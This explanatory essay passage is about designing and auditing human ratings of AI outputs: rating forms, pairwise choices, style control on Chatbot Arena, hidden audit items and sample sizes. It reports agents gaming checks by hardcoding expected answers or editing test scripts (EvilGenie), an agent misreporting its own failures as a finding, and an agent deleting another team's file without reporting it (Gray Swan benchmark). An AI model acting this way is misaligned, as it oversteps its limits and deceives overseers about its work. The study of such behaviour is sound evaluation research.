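Studies of AI-written arguments suggest that a negative signal helps only if it is accurate. When Palta and colleagues showed people an argument against every answer, ratings fell more for right answers than for wrong ones. The raspberry sound followed only losing spins, so it could not make players doubt a real win. A failed test is a similar signal if the test is correct, but a badly written test can fail good code.

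Accurate marks help little if they mostly identify failures that raters would have caught anyway. In the earlier example of 200 outputs, raters approved 36 of 60 partial failures and 6 of 60 plain ones, making 42 false approvals. Suppose that automatic checks mark 72 of the 120 failing outputs, and that raters reject every marked failure and approve unmarked ones at the same rates as before. If the checks mark 36 failures of each kind, about 17 false approvals remain. If they mark all 60 plain failures but only 12 partial ones, about 29 remain.

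Both figures hold only if raters judge unmarked outputs as they did before. But raters might take no mark as a sign that the output is sound, and approve more of the failures that the checks missed. A display could reduce this risk by distinguishing "passed" from "not checked". Slot machine designers never faced this problem, because the machine determines the result of every spin.

Showing a net result would be harder still. An AI tool can't measure how long the user would have taken without it, so any figure for time saved would be an estimate. If the tool's maker chose a generous estimate, the display could be another misleading success signal.

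Companies may also hesitate to show failures prominently if doing so makes the product less pleasant to use. The 2020 experiments suggest that existing users would mind this more than new ones. Paid raters are a better group to start with, since a developer can change what they see without changing the product.

A direct test would show raters the same outputs with the AI's claim of success, without it, or with the results of the checks in its place. Each rater would see only one version, which would avoid the order problem in the 2020 experiments. If the inference is right, replacing the claim with the check results should lower the false approval rate much more than hiding the claim, without making raters reject many more correct outputs.

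## Designing the rating task: what raters see, what they are asked and when

If raters see test results instead of an AI's claim of success but can answer only on a satisfaction scale, they may still give four stars out of five to an output that failed two tests. The designer also has to choose what to ask, when to ask it, whom to ask and what help to give them. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on tasks other than rating coding agents. For the rest, designers have to reason from related evidence.

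### What to show

The simplest rating form shows only the user's request and the output, without success signals such as a green tick. It works when raters can judge an output by reading it, as with a short translation into their own language. On harder tasks raters have to guess, as did the high school graduates who saw only DeepSeek R1's answers to science problems. Designers can check for guessing by including some outputs of known quality. If raters approve the good and bad ones about equally often, they need more information.

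Raters may also need the context of the request. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people choose between two replies in a conversation without showing them earlier messages that the original participants had seen. They warn that this may have affected how often the two groups agreed.

An agent's own summary saves reading time, but a rater who relies on it can repeat the agent's mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment on other AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise",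 tested whether agents could match a training technique from a recent paper. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement.

The summary is still part of what the user receives, and if raters never see it, they can't mark down a false one. The designer can show it to raters after they have judged the work, then ask whether it is accurate.

Raters can read independent test results quickly, but someone has to write the tests. The display should separate these results from those of tests the agent wrote for its own work, which are closer to the agent claiming its work is correct than to an independent check. Raters who see test results may stop looking at anything else. If their verdicts follow the tests even where an audit has found a test to be wrong, the ratings add no information beyond the test results.

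Raters checking factual claims need to see the relevant passages, because they can easily ignore a list of links. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini. Search results alone made no detectable difference to accuracy. Search results with selected quotations raised it from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Some failures appear only in the full record of what an agent did, as with the agent that passed 225 tests but sent its work to the wrong place. The record should come from the system that runs the agent, since an agent that can redirect error messages can control a log it keeps itself. The main drawback is the record's length, and a short index of files changed, commands that failed and tests that did not run would reduce how much raters have to read. If click data show that raters rarely open the record, it has little effect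 on their verdicts.

### Liking, correctness or net value

Raters can answer "How much do you like this response?" in a few seconds, and the question suits matters of taste, such as the tone of a birthday message. When a task has a right answer, the question lets raters count length, warmth and formatting as quality. A developer can detect this by comparing the ratings of outputs that have been checked and found equally correct. If the better-formatted ones still score higher, the ratings reflect more than correctness.

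A question about correctness should define "correct" and let raters decline to judge. Jain and colleagues let raters answer "Can't confidently assess", but counted that answer as an error when calculating accuracy. A developer preparing training data should leave such answers out, because recording them as a pass or a fail would be a guess. Raters who use the option constantly need better evidence or more time, while those who never use it on very hard tasks are probably still guessing.

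Users care most about an output's net value after the work of checking and fixing it, but paid raters who never fix the output have to imagine that value. The designer can instead ask them, "What would you have to change before using this?", which makes them think about specific faults. On a small sample, a developer can measure how long the checking and fixing actually take by timing someone who finishes the job.

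Epoch AI's tests show how to judge outputs against a fixed professional standard. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results on the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the first round covered six models and 11 tasks. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, which Hong and colleagues call a failed task because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back.

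*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The result covers only tasks that models still fail, which are part of Epoch's work. Before the first round, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Another organisation might also accept work that Epoch rejects.

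Raters can compare an output with a professional's finished work instead of a list of criteria. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an agent's work on a freelance project with the version a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the index's launch did so on 2.5%. Paying for every reference piece is expensive, but it prevents an AI output from winning just because it was compared with a worse one.

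### One overall score or separate questions

When raters give a single score, each one privately decides which faults are serious enough to fail an output, and some of the experts in *EduPanel* noticed an error without lowering their rating. Separate questions let the developer make that decision in advance.

Averaging the separate answers brings back the problem of partial returns. Suppose an output must meet 20 criteria, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but only 36% of its outputs meet all 20. If every criterion is essential, the developer should report the 36% figure. If some are minor, the developer can require only the essential ones and record the rest separately.

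Each added question takes raters more time, and their answer to one question can affect their answers to others. If their ratings for correctness, clarity and completeness almost always rise and fall together, even on outputs built to differ in just one of these, raters are probably reporting a single overall impression rather than judging each quality separately.

Follow-up questions can also make one answer take more work than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

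People who had to enter the right figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work seems to have made them more lenient without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

Many rating forms also make approving an output less work than criticizing it, because they ask for an explanation only after a low score. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge outputs and another correct them. A cheaper option, which they did not test, is to ask for a line of evidence with every verdict, so that approving an output no longer saves work.

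### Scores or pairwise choices

Pairwise choices remove leniency and make raters look more accurate. Raters with the d′ of 1.67 from the earlier example of 200 outputs pick the correct answer 88% of the time when it is paired with a failing one. The same raters are right 80% of the time when they judge one output at a time with no leaning towards approval or rejection.

But a pair contains twice as much to check. In the simplest model of how evidence accumulates, d′ grows with the square root of checking time. A rater who has to split the time for one output between two then has a d′ that is smaller by a factor of √2. If Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x, the chances of a right verdict are

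one output, full time: Φ(d′/2)

a pair, half the time each: Φ((d′/√2)/√2) = Φ(d′/2)

Both are 80%, so under this model the pairwise format gains nothing per minute of work, apart from removing leniency.

In many pairs, the two answers also don't differ in correctness. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and the two answers in a pair are independent, both are right in 16% of pairs and both are wrong in 36%. Raters have to judge these 52% of pairs on something else, such as style. In practice, answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, which makes such pairs even more common.

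The designer can add a "neither is acceptable" option or have raters pass or fail each answer before stating a preference. Otherwise, more than a third of pairs in the training data will have a failing answer marked as the winner. Randomly swapping the answers' left and right positions prevents raters' preference for one side from favouring either model.

Scoring each output separately lets raters record that all of them were bad, but one rater may give a 4 to an output that another would give a 3. Describing each point on the scale helps, for example by defining 4 as "usable after a small repair". The developer can check whether raters use the scale the same way by giving several of them the same outputs. If some raters score everything a point higher than others do, comparisons between models are reliable only when every rater sees a similar share of each model's outputs.

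### When to ask

Immediate ratings are easy to collect, so a developer can get one for nearly every output a rater sees. But they reflect only what the rater has noticed so far. A user knows more after fixing the output, and still more after seeing whether the customer's problem went away.

Many users don't respond when asked for a rating later. Suppose that 80 of 100 users were satisfied in the end. If 10% of the satisfied users and 30% of the others answer a follow-up message, the developer gets 8 good reports and 6 bad ones, and satisfaction appears to be 57%. If disappointed users have left, satisfaction could just as easily appear too high. It is better to choose a small random sample in advance and try to get an answer from everyone in it. If the people who reply gave different immediate ratings from those who don't, the replies are not representative.

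Asking raters later doesn't correct errors in their memory either. The developers in METR's study had already finished their tasks when they wrongly judged that AI had made them faster. Raters can report whether a repair worked, but the time it took should come from a log.

A developer can learn how much immediate ratings overstate quality by asking raters immediately and again later, then counting how often they change an approval to a rejection. Some raters may stick to their first answer to be consistent, so part of the sample should answer only the later question.

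Item-by-item ratings measure error rates much better than recalled impressions of a session, given how far off slot machine players' estimates of their wins were. Each rating also refers to a particular output, which the developer can check. But rating every item interrupts people, and labelling each result makes them pay more attention than they otherwise would. Asking about a random one in twenty outputs limits both problems. An end-of-month survey can still show whether people want to keep the tool.

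### Time limits, order and practice

A time limit restricts how much raters can check. Suppose a legal summary has 12 citations, each takes three minutes to look up, and the rater has ten minutes. The rater can check only three. If one of the 12 is false and the rater picks at random, the chance of finding it is 25%.

Suppose one of an output's 12 citations is false and each of four raters checks three. If each rater picks three at random, the chance that at least one finds the false citation is 68%. If they all start at the top of the page, they check the same three and the chance is 25%. Giving each rater a different three raises it to 100% for the same total time, provided each check is reliable. But a majority vote would then pass the output, because three of the four raters would have seen nothing wrong. When raters check different parts, one confirmed error should be enough to fail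 the output.

The benefit of extra time is less clear when nobody tells raters what to check. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time barely correlated with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Shi and colleagues found that people who took much longer with AI help did not consistently do better. Neither study assigned checking time at random. If most ratings arrive just before the deadline, the limit is probably too short.

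The order of items could matter because early outputs might shape a rater's opinion of the AI and because attention might fade later on. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of early outputs by making the first three figures all right or all wrong, which made no clear difference to how people judged the next seven. The evidence is mixed, though, as they also cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied too heavily on a system after seeing its strengths first. Beck and colleagues could not study other order effects because their software had not recorded the order of the tables. A developer should randomise the order and save it, then check whether approval rates drift during a session.

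Practice items can teach raters to separate real success from apparent success. The best support comes from Graydon's slot machine experiment, in which a short animation stopped novices from describing losing spins as gains. A version for AI ratings could pair a polished answer that fails with a plain one that works. Raters should also see polished answers that work and plain ones that fail, or they might learn that polish means failure. If they begin to reject polished correct outputs more often than plain correct ones, the training has gone too far.

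Practice may also help. Unassisted raters in the pool used by Jain and colleagues were 75.1% accurate in the first round and 82.7% in the last. Different people took part in each round, so some of that gain could come from weaker raters leaving.

### Who should judge

Raters need enough knowledge to recognise the errors that matter. In the emissions task, people caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were wrong under the task's accounting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

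Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but it had no clear effect on accuracy or on either kind of error. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might work better, though it can't give raters knowledge they lack. A bonus for accuracy also gives raters no reason to become stricter or more lenient, whereas a penalty for false approvals gives them a reason to be stricter.

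People's attitudes made more difference. About a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more favourable their views, the more errors they missed and the lower their accuracy. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some related trait may explain the pattern. The pattern is still a reason for caution when all the ratings come from people who chose to use the tool. Scoring raters on outputs of known quality is a more direct way to select them than asking for their opinions.

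Adding raters and taking a majority vote helps only on outputs that most raters judge correctly. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three raters and 87% with seven. If each rater catches a convincing but wrong output only 40% of the time, the majority vote catches it 35% of the time with three raters and 29% with seven.

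Panel size can also distort a comparison between two forms. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per question from unassisted raters but only about three from assisted raters. The larger panels made unassisted rating look better than it was, until the researchers removed the extra answers. On another dataset, their software had silently discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format.

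### What AI help does to raters' accuracy

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They tested nine ways of showing people this work against giving them no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and often wrong.

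Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. When the AI's verdict was right, people with this help were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted people (64.0% and 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

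The evidence that showing verdicts with reasoning does harm (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that quotations help (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, a benefit that clear could appear by chance nearly one time in five. The size of the benefit from quotations is also uncertain, because the unassisted group's two separate figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67% instead of the reported 69.3%.

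In the last round, when raters had more practice, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. A developer should therefore keep a random group of raters unassisted and repeat the comparison regularly.

Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help with 416 raters on 3,957 questions, on topics including facts, deception and unsafe plans. In one, Claude Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

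| Kind of help | All questions, without and with help | Questions the AI got wrong, without and with help | Change on questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Partly completed task | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Raters without help failed to recognise about 10% of unsafe detailed plans, compared with 19% for raters given three possible answers and 15% for those given the partly completed task.

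The study suggests that AI help led some people to wrong answers when they would otherwise have been right. It doesn't track individuals changing their minds, because the raters with and without help on each dataset were different people. Shi and colleagues also can't show that they assigned people to the groups at random.

Errors that raters copy from an AI assistant matter more if the ratings are used for training, because the raters all err in the same direction. If the assistant resembles the model being trained, the ratings may reward the model for its own errors.

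The two studies are compatible if help works best when it gives raters something to check and leaves the conclusion to them. The assistants in the later study could not search the web, so they could offer arguments but no sources. On a set of factual questions, raters who saw three possible answers were 26 points less accurate than those without help. But on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

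Critiques have a mixed record too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out faults in code. People did better with its help than without it, but no better than the model did alone. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing people one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not made no detectable difference. A critique that identifies a failing line of code, which the rater can run, may be more useful than one that only sounds critical, though neither study compared the two.

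If a designer wants to show raters an AI's verdict, the raters can record their own answers first. Both research teams cite earlier work in which this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. It takes extra time, but it also lets the developer measure harm by counting the right answers that raters change to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

AI can also do some of the judging alone. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the 280 uncertain sentences to people. Over all 1,918 sentences, accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with this division of work, and 91.3% when the people also had search results and quotations. But about 125 of the roughly 167 errors that remained were confident AI verdicts that no person had reviewed. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the work and found no gain on average. Anyone who accepts an AI's confident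 verdicts should also send a random sample of them to people.

### Redesigning a form for a coding agent

Suppose a company pays developers to rate an agent's repair of a bug that puts the wrong due date on invoices. The current form opens with the agent's message, "All tests pass, task complete", and a green tick. An AI reviewer's verdict, "Looks good, 92% confident", and a link to the code appear below. The rater has five minutes to give one to five stars for satisfaction. A rater who gives one or two stars must then explain the problem in a box that appears.

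The new form has three steps:

1. The rater sees the request, the changed code and the results of tests that the agent did not write: 31 passed, 2 failed and 4 not run. A short list from the system's log gives the files changed and the commands that failed. The rater answers "Does this do what the user asked?" with fully, partly, no or couldn't tell. A second question is "Would you add this to the product as it stands?" For each answer, the rater points to the test or line of code that decided it. The answers then lock.
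2. The agent's message appears, and the rater marks each claim in it as supported, contradicted or impossible to check.
3. For a random one in twenty outputs, including rejected ones, another developer finishes the job with a timer running.

An output counts as approved only if the rater answers "fully" and "yes". Partial successes go into a class of their own.

| Before | After | Reason | Basis |
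|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message comes first | Message follows a locked verdict | A false claim can't affect the verdict, but still counts against the agent | Inferred |
| AI reviewer's verdict and confidence | Test results and log entries | Raters get evidence without an AI's conclusion | Tested on fact-checking by Jain and colleagues |
| Stars for satisfaction | Questions about the request and readiness for use | Style or a useful fragment can't earn approval alone | Inferred |
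| Explanation only after a low score | Evidence for every answer | Approval no longer saves work | Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work; the equal workload is inferred |
| Five minutes | Twelve minutes and a "couldn't tell" option | Raters have time to run a check and needn't guess | Inferred |
| No follow-up | Timed completion of a sample | It measures repair costs that raters never pay | Inferred |

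The change to the agent's message is the least certain to help. AI judges that could see the code were not noticeably swayed by such messages, and developers may not be either. But the change adds little work, since raters read the same material in a different order. Removing the AI verdict has the best support, though the evidence comes from sentences rather than code. No experiment has tested the whole form.

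The new form also produces fewer ratings, because each one takes twelve minutes instead of five. In 100 hours, raters could judge 1,200 outputs with the old form or 500 with the new one. Suppose they approve 90% of correct outputs and 50% of failures with the old form, and 88% and 17% with the new one, the same rates as with the better display in the earlier example. The company wants to compare a model that succeeds on 50% of tasks with one that succeeds on 40%, and it divides the ratings equally between them.

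The expected gap in approvals is 4 points on the old form, with a standard error of 2.7, and 7 points on the new one, with a standard error of 4.5. Both gaps are about one and a half times their standard error, so the 500 careful ratings are at least as informative as the 1,200 quick ones. If the weaker model's failures are more persuasive and raters on the old form approve 70% of them, its approval rate will be 78%, compared with 70% for the better model. In that case, collecting more ratings on the old form would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

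## Correcting and auditing ratings after collection

A developer who already has thousands of ratings from a flawed form can statistically correct them for raters' bias toward a measurable feature of the outputs, such as length. But no statistical correction can show which individual approvals were wrong, so the developer also needs an audit that uses outputs of known quality.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

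The Bradley-Terry formula is easier to extend when written in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 62% chance has log-odds of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If models A and B have strengths θA and θB, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB

To separate strength from style, the developer adds a term for a feature s, such as the length of the answer:

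log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB + γ(sA − sB)

Here γ is how much one extra unit of the feature raises the log-odds of winning. Suppose A wins 62% of its contests with B, its answers are one unit longer than B's, and γ is 0.35. Without the extra length, A's log-odds would be 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14, or a win rate of about 53%, so most of A's lead came from length.

The developer estimates the strengths and γ together, which works only if the length difference varies across comparisons. If A's answers were always one unit longer than B's and there were no other models, strength and length would explain A's wins equally well.

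### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena had collected more than 240,000 votes comparing pairs of anonymous models when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena*. In August 2024 its operators introduced "style control", partly because they wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS added four features to its rating formula: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by the sum of their values. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

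Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, the one with an extra unit of length would win 56% of contests, and the one with an extra unit of lists would win just under 51%.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length. The same can happen with anything else the regression omits, including whether the answer is correct.

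The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same. Five models were tied for sixth place before the correction, so a fairly small change in score could probably move a model several places.

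The operators later extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment.

### When the correction removes too much

The regression compares longer answers with shorter ones, but these usually differ in content too. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. In that case, γ includes some credit the answer deserves for its quality.

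Suppose that in the earlier example raters' preference for length accounts for only 0.15 of the 0.35, and the useful content of longer answers for the other 0.20. The developer should then subtract 0.15, which leaves A with a win rate of 58%. Subtracting the full 0.35 gives 53% and penalises A for being informative. The correction can also remove too little if the extra words make answers worse, because raters' dislike of the added content partly offsets their preference for length.

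Pairs of answers with the same content but different styles avoid this problem. The two strengths cancel, leaving

log-odds that the longer version wins = γ × (difference in length)

If raters choose the longer version in 53.7% of pairs that differ by one unit, γ is 0.15. The developer needs many pairs, because even 1,000 independent pairs give a margin of error of about ±0.12 on γ.

It is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its content. Raters usually rejected the longer version in the rewritten pairs of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so γ would be negative there, but γ was positive on Chatbot Arena. Formatting is easier to isolate because a program can remove bold type and headers without changing the words. But raters who see the same words twice may pay unusual attention to the formatting. A developer could instead take ordinary pairs of different answers and remove the formatting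 from one randomly chosen answer in each pair.

Whether to correct ratings depends on what the developer wants to know. The uncorrected ranking is right for predicting which model people will choose, because they will see each model's style as well as its content.

### The Llama 4 dispute and current practice

Style control can't help if the raters judged a different model from the one users get. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard in an "experimental" version. After users raised questions, the operators, by then called LMArena, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to add the version whose weights Meta had released, and changed its rules.

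The votes may have been sincere, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the released model. The episode shows that a developer can tailor a model to the people who will rate it, though the statement doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate.

The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require a developer that offers early access to a model on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the correct version. A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release.

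Developers may still test several variants privately, so the released variant should be rated on fresh votes, collected after it was chosen. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, collects 1,000 votes on each and releases the one with the highest win rate. Luck alone will make that variant look about 2.4 percentage points better than it is, on average. Fresh votes remove this error, but they don't remove the bias from a preference for style that the new voters share.

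Arena still uses terms like γ. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began to correct for two biases in contests that interrupt a user's chat with one model. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. In August 2025 Arena set its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default for chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control for a rival leaderboard.

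Arena also discards some votes before fitting the formula. In July 2025 its filter for over-repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity removed less than 4%. Two months later it added a filter for people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

For AI agents, Arena has added measures of behaviour, such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. It has already had to repair two of them. One measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The other measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands, so a model that never failed got no credit. Both now reward getting things right the first time.

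### Hidden test items

The developer can measure how often raters approve failures by mixing outputs of known quality into their ordinary work. Raters should know that their work includes checks, but not which outputs are checks. The best failing items are the model's own failures, with their usual tone and closing message, because crude planted errors would make the raters look more accurate than they are. The developer should also include correct outputs, or a rater who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

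Partial successes need their own group because raters in the earlier example of 200 outputs approved 60% of partial successes but only 10% of plain failures. If 80% of the model's failures in real use are partial, those raters would approve 50% of its failures, rather than the 35% in the example. The developer should therefore weight the two approval rates by how common each kind of failure is in real use.

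The audit also allows a correction that doesn't depend on style. If raters approve a share h of correct outputs and a share f of failures, then

real success rate = (approval rate − f) / (h − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, the raters approved 57% of all outputs, so the formula gives a success rate of (57 − 35)/(90 − 35), or 40%, which matches the real rate.

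Each model needs its own audit, because some models' failures are more persuasive than others'. In the earlier coding example, the weaker model got 78% approval on the old form and the stronger model got 70%. Using each model's own false approval rate (70% and 50%, respectively), the formula gives real success rates of (78 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 40% and (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 50%, which ranks the models correctly.

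Dividing by h − f also enlarges any error in the approval rate. For the weaker model, it multiplies the error by five, so an error of 3 percentage points becomes 15. If raters approve good and bad outputs equally often, h − f is zero, and the share of good outputs can't be estimated from the ratings.

A developer can learn little about one rater from a few hidden items. If a rater approves five failing items out of ten, their long-run approval rate for such items could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The developer can draw conclusions about the form or the whole group much sooner. The developer also needs to replace the items regularly, since raters may recognise them or discuss them with each other.

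### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new interface lowers the false approval rate, and randomly assigns each rater to the old or the new one. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the false approval rate is p₁ with the old interface and p₂ with the new one, each interface needs about

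n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of failing outputs. The number 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. The same formula works for approvals of correct outputs.

| Change the developer wants to detect | Judgements per interface |
|---|---|
| False approvals fall from 35% to 17% | about 90 failing outputs |
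| False approvals fall from 35% to 30% | about 1,370 failing outputs |
| Approvals of correct outputs fall from 90% to 85% | about 680 correct outputs |

The 5-point fall needs about 15 times as many judgements as the 18-point fall, mainly because the formula squares the difference. A test with 90 judgements per interface would detect the 5-point fall only about one time in nine, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence against a fall of that size. The last row matters because an interface could reduce false approvals just by making raters stricter.

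Only failing outputs count towards the first two rows. If 5% of ordinary outputs fail, raters would have to judge about 27,000 of them per interface to reach 1,370 failures. Hidden items make the test practical by reducing the number of outputs raters must judge.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, but one rater's repeated judgements are not. A lenient rater approves many failures whichever interface they use. If one person made all 90 judgements with the old interface and another made all 90 with the new one, the test would mostly compare the two raters.

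To allow for this, the developer multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of judgements per rater, and ρ measures how similar one rater's judgements are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements from different raters, and 1 if they are identical. If each rater makes 20 judgements and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The smaller test then needs about 260 judgements per interface from 13 raters, and the larger one needs about 3,970 from 200 raters.

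Recruiting more raters helps more than collecting more judgements from the same ones. If the correlation between judgements by the same rater (ρ) is 0.1, ten raters can never supply more information than 100 independent judgements, however many they make. The outputs should vary too, because 90 people judging the same failure can show only how persuasive that failure is.

Each rater could instead use both interfaces, on different outputs, so that their leniency affects both equally. But the slot machine experiments showed that the order of two versions can matter, so half the raters should start with one interface and half with the other.

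### Checks after training

An audit is no longer valid once the developer trains the model on the ratings. Suppose the model in the example still succeeds on 40% of tasks after training, but raters now approve 92% of its correct outputs, up from 90%, and 52% of its failures, up from 35%. Overall approval rises from 57% to 68%. A developer who reused the old audit would calculate a success rate of (68 − 35)/(90 − 35), or 60%, and report a 20-point improvement when the actual rate is still 40%.

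The developer can set some tasks aside before training and run both the old and the new model on them afterwards. Raters whose judgements were not in the training data then rate both sets of outputs without knowing which model produced which. Independent tests or experts check the same outputs. Comparing the ratings with these checks suggests what training did.

| Reward model's score | Fresh raters' approval | Real quality | Likely explanation |
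|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The model improved, though it may also have become more persuasive |
| Rises | No change | No change | The model exploits a quirk of the reward model or the original raters |
| Rises | Rises | No change | The model became more persuasive |
| Rises | No change | Rises | Raters can't see the improvement or don't like it |

New raters can't replace the independent check, because they may share the original raters' biases. An AI judge might not be able to replace it either. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

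Software tests are independent only if the model can't see or change them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents a folder containing the problem, some of its test cases and the testing script. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the script. *EvilGenie* also withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. In clear instances of cheating, these hidden tests caught little that an AI judge missed. The developer should therefore check how a program passed its tests as well as whether it passed.

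### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. For the cheating benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A rater who checked only the free space would have approved the work.

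The middle column below gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated. The last column is calculated on the assumption that every cheat looks like a success and that half of the honest runs succeed.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of apparent successes that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 67% |
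| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 77% |

Under these assumptions, Gemini 3.8 Flash would appear to succeed in 81% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 50%, so a developer who counted only apparent successes would choose the model that cheats most.

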